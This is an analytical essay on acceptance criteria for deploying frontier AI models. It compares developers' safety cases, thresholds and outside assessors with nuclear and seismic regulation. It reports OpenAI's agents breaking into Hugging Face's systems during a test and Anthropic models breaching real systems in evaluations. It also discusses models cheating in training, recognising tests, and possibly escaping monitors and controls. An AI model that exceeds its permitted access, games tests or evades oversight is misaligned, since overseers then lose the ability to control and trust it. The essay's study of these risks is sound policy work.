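Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic itself rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment here means that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

An earlier Anthropic report shows the kind of argument that can support such a rating. In 2025 the company examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", arguing that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it would have struggled to hide any it did have, and that monitoring would limit what it could do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion.

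Each part of that argument gets harder to make as models improve, because a more capable model may hide its goals better and people will trust it with more work. "Low" implies more risk than "very low", but neither has a number attached, so a reader cannot tell how much more, or whether Anthropic used the same scale for both. The warhead laboratories had a similar problem while they lacked an agreed definition of *U*, though they at least had a ratio whose definition people could argue about. Anyone disputing a "low" rating has to dispute the evidence behind it piece by piece.

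### Safety documentation before further training

Some of the danger arises before release. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their abilities. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A rule that applied only on release day would not have covered these incidents.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and automated graders reward the results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models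 safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or public release.

The guidelines would have developers clean up training tasks so that models are not rewarded for cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop a run if that rate passes a set level. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior staff, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

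Separate vetoes, like redundant software, help most when their failures are independent. Reviewers who all read the same documentation may all miss a flaw it omits, and they also work for the same company. OpenAI proposes to hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to care about safety but would not make them independent.

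OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a wider process. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the product. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

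This resembles Finland's stepwise licensing in that each increase in access has to be justified. In Finland, however, a separate regulator had to give a favourable opinion before the government could let Posiva operate. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its own Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but this wording doesn't specify how often that happens.

By December OpenAI was also proposing that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal left open who would enforce the limits. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

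### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying their assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

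| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its activity and monitoring records from that run; METR sets priorities within the agreed scope |
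| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and safety documentation; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, though not what it is.

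Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo talks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come from the published terms. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

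OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a pilot, and the assessors will see far more than outsiders who can only query a finished model. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. An employee who wanted to know whether a risk was being ignored would ask colleagues and read their messages. The assessors need permission to question staff and cannot read their messages at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research institute GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

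Time also limits outside reviews. METR staff and another outside researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Longer visits should help, but reviewers who depend on AI to read the evidence may share some of the blind spots of the systems they are reviewing.

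OpenAI's four assessors work under contracts that the company negotiated, on questions it agreed to, whereas the board that reviewed Yucca Mountain had the legal power to demand documents and answered to Congress. Thezvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In California, the state may do that instead. It sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the assessments, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

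## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the eight cases, someone other than the developer writes the acceptance criterion, judges whether the project meets it, or both. AI developers still write most of their own criteria and do most of the judging themselves. The table compares the cases on the six questions that anyone writing a criterion has to answer.

| Case | Claim | Period | Number | Standard of proof | Judge | Follow-up |
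|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater models | The forecast is good enough for a stated use | Usually years to decades | Sometimes an error limit for one site | "Validation" or "evaluation" | The agency that uses the forecast | Occasional post-audits |
| US reactors | The plant adequately protects the public | The licence term, which the NRC can extend | Goals of 0.1% of existing risks; core damage below 10⁻⁴ a year | Reasonable assurance | NRC | Inspections; new orders when hazards come to light |
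| US seismic codes | An ordinary new building will not collapse | 50 years | About 1% | Compliance with a prescribed calculation | Volunteer committees write the rules; local officials apply them | New maps, mostly for new buildings |
| Yucca Mountain | The dose to a highly exposed person stays within limits | One million years | 15 millirem a year, later 100 | Reasonable expectation | NRC, which never finished | Performance confirmation, never started |
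| WIPP | Releases stay within limits | 10,000 years | Under 1 in 10 of exceeding the limit; under 1 in 1,000 of exceeding ten times the limit | Reasonable expectation, with 95% confidence for sampling error | EPA | Renewal every five years; ten monitored quantities |
| Finland and Sweden | Dose, release or risk stays within limits | Up to one million years | 0.1 millisievert a year, then release limits (Finland); a yearly risk of one in a million (Sweden) | Verbal, and stricter at each step | The government, advised by the regulator | Further approvals; updated safety cases |
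| US warheads | Each type is safe and works without a test | One year | A margin comfortably larger than the uncertainty; no legal threshold | Expert judgment | Laboratory directors and a military commander | Yearly reassessment; dismantling of samples |
| Frontier AI models | Safeguards keep the risk acceptable | None stated | Sizes of harm, but no limit on their probability | "Sufficiently minimized", "adequate" | The developer | Monitoring; first outside assessments |

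### Where the numbers came from

Most of the limits are based on risks people already bear or on what engineers already build. The NRC set its limit at a thousandth of existing death rates, and the seismic committees based theirs on the calculated risk of western buildings. As early as 1976, the NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, proposed that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC, the committee defined "serious" as about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

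The Atomic Industrial Forum started instead from the number of accidents the country might tolerate. It wanted no more than about one accident like Three Mile Island in several decades across all American reactors, and proposed limiting the chance to one in 10,000 a year for each reactor. That works out at one accident every 33 years for 300 reactors, or one a century for 100. This method has the advantage of tightening the limit for each plant as the number of plants grows.

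Comparisons are easy to explain, and regulators can use them without deciding what a life is worth. But Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. A risk that is tolerable when the alternative is worse may be intolerable when a safer design costs little more. A limit set by comparison also changes when its baseline does. Americans are more likely to die in accidents now than in the 1980s, largely because of drug overdoses, so recalculating the 0.1% goal today would loosen it, even though nobody has decided that reactors may be more dangerous.

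### Subsidiary goals

Reactor regulators use core damage as a subsidiary goal in place of deaths, building-code writers use collapse, and AI developers use scores on capability tests.

In 1991 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to follow the ACRS's guidelines for subsidiary goals. Each goal should be consistent with the one above it, simpler to apply, understandable to the public, and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The proposed limit on large releases failed the last condition, although the commissioners had believed it was within a factor of ten of the health goals. Staff discovered the mismatch only by working out how the limit related to the harm. The AI frameworks contain no comparable calculation from a test score to an expected number of deaths.

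Subsidiary goals are also biased towards what analysts can calculate. In 1987 the ACRS wanted a separate objective for how well a plant's staff ran it. The commissioners agreed that this was vital but declined to give it more prominence in the policy because they thought the wording already implied it. A badly run plant can therefore still meet the core damage goal in analysts' calculations.

A subsidiary goal can become important in its own right. Core damage that kills nobody can still force an evacuation or destroy public confidence. According to NRC (2000), the ACRS had recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental goal, but the commissioners refused that year to adopt even a version without a number as a fundamental goal.

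### Assumptions fixed by rule

Where nobody could predict something, regulators often wrote an assumption into the rule. Reactor analysts must assume a resident lives one mile from the plant if nobody lives closer. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy must vary its assumptions about geology, water and climate but assume that society and technology stay as they are.

Some of these assumptions look like technical details but can change the calculated result. Yucca Mountain has separate limits on groundwater contamination, and eCFR requires the department to average the contamination over 3,000 acre-feet of water, or about 3.7 billion litres. If half that volume would still contain all the contamination, halving the figure in the rule would double the calculated concentration without any change to the repository.

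Fixing such assumptions lets a hearing end and makes applicants comparable. But the result then depends on those assumptions, and readers may mistake it for a forecast. The practice is easiest to defend when everyone knows which way the assumption errs. An imaginary resident can only make a remote reactor look more dangerous, whereas WIPP's fixed drilling rate could be too high or too low. Each AI developer makes its own assumptions about how skilled and persistent an attacker will be, so their conclusions are hard to compare.

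### Numerical limits with verbal proof

Even where the limit is numerical, the standard of proof is usually stated in words. For example, EPA's *RPPCR Response to Comments* (2025) again reports a "reasonable expectation" of compliance for WIPP's two replacement panels.

A verbal standard and a numerical goal may not match. In its 1986 policy, the NRC aimed to provide "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at any American plant. If every reactor only just met the core damage benchmark, the country would have about a 75% chance of avoiding such an accident for 30 years. To raise that chance to 95%, each reactor would need a core damage frequency of about one in 55,000 a year. The policy does not specify whether 75% or 95% counts as reasonable assurance.

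Part of the standard has to be stated in words rather than numbers, because a confidence level such as WIPP's 95% cannot measure whether the model is the right one. This can make it hard for outsiders to show that an applicant has failed to meet the standard.

The NRC must find a "substantial" increase in safety before it orders improvements beyond adequate protection. The commissioners have set no threshold for this increase, but staff guidelines treat a cut in core damage frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ a year as clearly substantial. Only a plant whose core damage frequency is above 10⁻⁴ a year could achieve so large a cut, so most cases remain a matter of judgment.

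### Approval in steps and approval that expires

Finland and Sweden ask for more evidence before each step, while WIPP and the warhead laboratories have to renew a judgment about something that already exists. Approving a project in steps suits decisions that are hard to reverse, because the regulator can refuse before the damage is done. Renewing the judgment is more useful when knowledge improves or the system changes after approval.

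Renewal also works best when the system changes little. Each review of WIPP can build on the last because the salt and most of the waste are still there. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and what it learned from the old model applies to the new one only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### What the judge has at stake

The 1954 law that required adequate protection also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for promoting nuclear power. According to the NRC, the AEC gradually lost credibility on safety because it gave priority to its military and promotional work. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and made the new NRC responsible only for regulation. The NRC later acknowledged that Congress had acted at least partly because it saw a conflict of interest.

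Chauncey Starr, the industry researcher who proposed his own reactor goals, thought self-interest could lead plant owners to take many of the precautions a regulator would otherwise have to require. An accident can destroy a very expensive plant, so he argued that owners might need more safety to protect their investment than the public would demand. He wanted the regulator to concentrate on features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote sites, and to check that owners acted in their own financial interest.

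The argument from the builder's self-interest is fairly strong for core damage, since the accident at Three Mile Island ruined the reactor while harming few if any people outside. It is weak for repositories, because a leak in 10,000 years will cost the builder nothing. For AI developers its strength is in between, because a deceptive model is bad for business but one that helps a few users attack strangers may still sell well. An independent judge therefore matters most when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or comes long after the builder has been paid.

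Among the older cases, the warhead laboratories are the main exception to outside judgment, because few outsiders have the clearance or expertise to judge their work. AI developers can also argue that few outsiders have the necessary expertise, but secrecy is less of an obstacle for them because they can choose whom to give access.

### If the judgment turns out to be wrong

It is fair to accept less evidence in advance when a mistake can be corrected and someone would notice it in time. A reactor's owner can add equipment, and a weapons laboratory can replace a part. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, or undo an attack. In a sealed repository, anyone is unlikely to notice a mistake in time to correct it.

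The cases also differ in how far their forecasts go beyond experience. Warhead designers have tried to stay close to tested designs, while the Yucca Mountain team had to extrapolate a few years of corrosion tests to a million years. AI developers have plenty of recent experience with earlier models, but they build each new model to do things its predecessor could not.

Most building failures are local, and engineers can learn from the first few. They have less chance to do so when many structures share a flaw. An error in a seismic code could weaken thousands of buildings that the same earthquake then shakes, and a design fault could affect every warhead of one type. Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, so if one person finds a way around its safeguards, the method can spread quickly. A low failure rate in separate trials is weak evidence that a shared flaw won't cause many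 failures at once.

### Did independent review change anything?

In January 1987 NRC staff proposed a plan for using the new safety goals. The ACRS reviewed it and told the commissioners it was unsuitable. The committee wanted staff to use the goals to judge the regulations, not individual plants, and to arrange the goals in a clear hierarchy. In November the commissioners sided with the committee and ordered a new plan. The review had a lasting effect on the policy, although it did not by itself alter any plant's licence.

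A review from the previous decade shows the more common result. Workers digging the foundations for two reactors at the partly built North Anna plant in Virginia had found a geological fault under the plant. An NRC appeal board decided that the fault was inactive and that the design needed no changes, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976). In 2011 an earthquake on a different fault shook the plant harder than its designers had assumed, but caused no serious damage.

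Outside review in these cases seldom turned an approval into a refusal, but it more often changed the evidence or the conditions, so counting approvals and refusals understates what reviewers achieve. Citizens' groups failed to stop the licence renewal at Oyster Creek, the New Jersey plant with the corroded steel shell. But within eight months of their first challenge, the operator had promised an ultrasonic test before the renewal began, further tests every ten years and an extra set about four years after the first. The NRC's account does not prove that the groups caused these promises, but the timing suggests that they helped.

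### Failures inside and outside the accepted model

In 1956 the AEC told Congress that reactor safety depended first on recognising all possible accidents, but by 1987 the ACRS thought risk analyses would inevitably be incomplete.

Most of the failures in these cases support the later view. A late safety addition blocked the coolant at Fermi 1, and cat litter burst a drum at WIPP. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test that was supposed to be contained. At Fukushima the model included tsunamis, but the assumed wave was too low. Three Mile Island is harder to classify, because Rasmussen's risk study had covered that kind of accident but the regulations had focused on a different kind.

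This record is partly a result of selection, because engineers guard against the failures they foresee, so a larger share of the failures that still occur will be surprises. Still, the record is a reason not to rely too heavily on a wide margin within a single model. The 50-fold margin at Yucca Mountain protects against errors in the quantities the department modelled, but not necessarily against a process it left out.

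### How far acceptance is a political judgment

The ACRS described setting safety criteria as a predominantly social and political task and treated estimating the risk as a separate, technical one. The legal scholar Howard Latin describes the same customary division in the regulation of toxic substances, where scientists "ostensibly" assess the risk and officials then weigh it against other interests.

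In practice, the calculation also uses figures that rest on value judgments, and no experiment could show that these figures are right. The ACRS proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, to give more weight to large disasters. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each would count as only 1,000. The committee also proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent an early death but only $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer.

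Sheila Jasanoff goes further in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, arguing that no boundary between science and policy exists until advisers and officials draw it as they work. She also describes how opponents take scientific claims apart during rule-making, and how regulators must then reconstruct a plausible scientific rationale to make the decision legitimate. EPA did much the same when it dropped the comparison with Colorado and justified a lower limit on different grounds. Adding independent scientists may improve the evidence, but on this view it cannot remove politics from the decision.

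The reply is that a published criterion still constrains the people who apply it. The ACRS made a modest version of this argument in 1979, when it said numerical goals could be "yardsticks" for engineering judgment. The NRC's trial of the goals gave the argument some support. By 1985, staff had compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent. But they conceded that this finding depended on how they applied the goals, how they treated uncertainty and what else they took into account. The decisions may also have matched the goals partly because both came from the same agency.

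A criterion lets outsiders see when a decision-maker departs from it, though it does not make the decision. The easier it is for the decision-maker to change the criterion, the less it constrains them. EPA can amend the Yucca Mountain limits only by publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development by issuing a new version of its own policy. California can now fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer published, but the developer still decides most of what it promises there.

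## What acceptance criteria for AI deployment could look like

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two AI developers proposed rules for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and rules to keep AI's abilities from advancing faster than its safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Neither text provides a full acceptance criterion, but with earlier research they suggest answers to most of the six questions.

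### A claim about a stated use

Product safety standards start from a product's purpose and foreseeable misuse. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. It sorts the field's open problems by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations have not put accepted methods into practice. This helps separate the gaps that need research from those that mainly need effort, such as writing down the misuses a developer already worries about.

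One option is to approve a model only for a stated use. The developer would claim that the model will not cause a specific harm when offered to certain users, in a certain service, with certain safeguards. The same model might be approved for vetted security teams but not for the general public, and might need a separate and much harder argument before anyone could download it. OpenAI's limited release of Astra already resembles this. But a general assistant's stated use covers almost anything, so the developer has to make the claim precise by specifying the harm and the form of access.

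### Approval that expires

The company policies in force set no fixed period for an approval. An approval could instead last for a fixed time, as WIPP's does, and end early after a material change such as further training, new tools or a weaker filter. It should also end early if someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, because that makes the earlier tests out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

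Amodei would add a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer. A wait does little unless someone uses the time to look for problems and can extend it if they find any.

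### Risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three kinds of limit:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it to pick out models for closer study.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

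Koessler and her colleagues recommended that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The capability thresholds would be subsidiary goals, much like limits on core damage in reactor regulation. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable just because it wants to release the model. They did not want risk thresholds to settle decisions automatically, because risk estimates are unreliable and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

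Later work has tried to specify the steps that connect a tolerable level of risk to a test result. Ziosi and colleagues point to a framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), adapted from nuclear power and aviation. It translates a company's overall risk tolerance into measurable signs of danger and pairs these with measurable requirements for safeguards.

### What a limit of one in 10,000 would take to show

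Suppose a regulator limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 for each year that a model is in service. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 model-years

without a catastrophe. With 20 models in service at any time, that is 1,500 years. Five clean years would give 100 model-years and show only that the yearly chance is probably below 3%. Even this treats every model as equally dangerous.

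The regulator therefore has to work backwards from the limit to something testers can measure, as the NRC did with core damage. The inputs here are invented. Suppose the regulator reserves half of the one in 10,000 for deliberate misuse. One capable group a year tries to use the model for mass harm, and the model's full help would raise the group's chance of success by one percentage point. The safeguards may then fail against at most this share of groups:

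0.00005 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 0.005

If one group tried to defeat the safeguards each year, the safeguards could fail against no more than one group in 200. Testers could support that figure with 600 failed attempts, each as skilled and persistent as a real group's, which would be expensive but possible. If ten groups tried each year, the same annual risk would allow the safeguards to fail against only one in 2,000, and testers would need 6,000 attempts. The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on how many groups try each year, which an intelligence agency may know better than a developer does.

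### Adding up the releases

A limit for each model can also hide the total. If developers make 20 releases a year and accept a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe from each, the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's releases is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%.

| Chance of catastrophe accepted for each release | Total for one year's 20 releases | Total for ten years' releases |
|---|---|---|
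| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

To keep the total risk from each year's releases to one in 1,000, the risk from each release would have to stay below about one in 20,000. The Atomic Industrial Forum derived its reactor limit the same way.

The table assumes that the releases fail independently. If all 20 models shared the same flaw, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as one in 1,000, but several might then happen together. In either case, a company cannot apply an industry-wide limit alone, because it does not control how many models its rivals release. This is a strong argument for setting the limit through a public body, or at least an industry agreement.

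### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has proposed requiring proof of safeguards at successive levels of capability, with thresholds that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company would base the levels on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and that it considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

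Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity falls smoothly as models improve, but it is difficult to compare across companies because their models split text into pieces differently. For example, if one model splits a phrase into two pieces and assigns each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If another model treats the same phrase as one piece and assigns it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models give the whole phrase the same probability.

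Measuring per character on an agreed text would fix that problem but not others. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a capability threshold, since nobody has calculated how a given fall in perplexity changes the chance of a catastrophe. It seems better suited to picking out models that need a closer look, the role Koessler and her colleagues gave to computing power.

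The condition for passing the first level is more promising. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), this condition would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Outsiders could test this by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. OpenAI has not yet said how many the monitors would need to catch.

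### The debate about safety cases

Many researchers propose presenting the evidence as a safety case, a format first used formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the format to AI and describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls are strong enough to stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for its safety. The first kind is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once models improve enough, as happened to OpenAI with Astra and cyberattacks.

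In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for problems and did not find them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want the argument to begin before training, cover the organisation as well as the model, and continue until the model is retired. They argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI unless researchers also carry over the methods.

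They also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published framework claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. That explanation is needed because a low test score shows an absence of risk only if the test was hard enough and the model performed as well as it could.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies mainly to the version AI researchers have adopted. This reply is only partly convincing, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to favour supporting evidence, however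 early it starts collecting it.

As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons not to use both. Red teams at the warhead laboratories do much the same job as a risk case, and so did Yucca Mountain's review board when it warned about corrosion.

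The critics have a stronger case about training. A developer's choice of training tasks can make a model more likely to cheat, and a review that starts with the finished model may never examine that choice. OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation before further training partly answers this criticism. However, AI developers know much less about which training decisions produce a trustworthy model than aircraft engineers know about which design decisions make an engine safer. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine.

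### Judges and stages

Amodei's proposal goes further than OpenAI's on who should judge. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Under the law, training or deployment could also be blocked if a model passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. Individual states could still set stricter rules, and companies that complied with the law would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. Liability is useful, but a company cannot fully compensate people for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

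Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying that interpreting its standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". All standards of proof in this field require judgment, which makes the choice of who interprets them more important.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory reports and audits but doubts that either would be very effective. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and says Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. This worry is justified if the judge only reads reports, but it matters less if the judge can choose the tests, examine the model and refuse permission to deploy it.

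A judge can also approve a release in stages, and a version of the rule of three shows how fast the stages should grow. After *n* monitored tasks without a serious incident, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many tasks, the expected number of incidents could still be as high as

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

After a stage with no incidents, a tenfold expansion could bring about 30 incidents and a doubling about six, whether that stage had a thousand tasks or a million. Expanding in small steps therefore limits the damage from failures that people can notice and survive, but it gives little protection if a single incident is intolerable.

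### An illustrative criterion

The criterion below combines these pieces for a model that people use through its developer's servers. The size of the harm comes from California's SB 53, and most of the other numbers are only examples.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which claim? | Neither misuse of the model nor its own actions will cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage |
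| Over what period? | Twelve months, or until the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens a safeguard, if that is sooner |
| Against what number? | A goal of less than one in 10,000 a year, half for misuse and half for the model's own actions. In testing, safeguards must stop at least 199 of 200 skilled attempts at misuse, and controls at least 199 of 200 attempts by the model to cause harm |
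| By what standard of proof? | Reasonable expectation, based on a safety case that starts before training, a risk case by other people, and tests that the judge chooses. Test results must meet their limits with 95% confidence |
| Who judges? | A public agency that can refuse. Developers pay for reviews through a general fee and do not choose the reviewers |
| With what follow-up? | Release in stages, each at most twice as large as the last; prompt reports of serious incidents; a return to the previous stage if monitors find a breach; a comparison of forecasts with results at each renewal |

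The limit for misuse comes from the earlier calculation. The limit for the model's own actions depends on a cap like the one British nuclear guidelines placed on software. However well the developer thinks it has trained the model, it may not claim a chance below one in 100 that the model will attempt catastrophic harm in a given year. The controls around the model must supply the rest:

0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005

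Suppose testers make 600 skilled attempts at misuse and three succeed. The observed failure rate is exactly one in 200, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.3%, or one in 77, so the model fails. The developer can repair the safeguards and apply again, but would need 600 new attempts, because repeating the old ones would mainly show that it had fixed the known faults.

The criterion tests two steps in the calculation and relies on published estimates for the others, such as the number of dangerous groups. Anyone can dispute those estimates, so meeting the criterion does not prove that the risk is below one in 10,000.

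### Objections to carrying the older standards over

Scientists have no agreed theory for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. The forecasts for repositories were uncertain, but they rested on chemistry and geology that scientists had studied for decades. The best reply to this objection is that the criterion gives a model's training little credit and relies mostly on controls, which testers can attack directly. That reply works only while the controls can contain the model. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. If a model can find ways out that no tester would think of, 600 failed attempts by testers are poor evidence that the controls will hold, and the agency should refuse permission.

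A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, measure how often the model recognises them as tests, and count only the results they have reason to trust. Staged release adds evidence from real use, where the model has more to gain from misbehaving. None of this would expose a model that does no harm until it has wide access. That possibility is the main reason for the cap on what a developer may claim for training, though the figure of one in 100 is a guess. If the true chance is one in ten, the same controls would leave a risk ten times what the goal allows.

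Because models are replaced within months, the length of a review is also a practical problem. A 60-day review would take up a third of the commercial life of a model replaced after six months. But much of what an AI review would examine does not change with each model, including the monitoring system, the security of the servers and the procedure for handling incidents. The agency could approve these in advance and use the 60 days to review what is new. Carrying over test results from the old model would be harder, because the agency would have to measure how close the new design is to a tested one, which is the same problem the warhead laboratories face.

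No later check can address some failures, so irreversible steps should meet a stricter standard beforehand. The illustrative criterion covers only hosted models, so publishing a model for download would need its own criterion that gives little or no credit for follow-up. The illustrative criterion also applies too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, stages that Amodei's risk assessments would cover.

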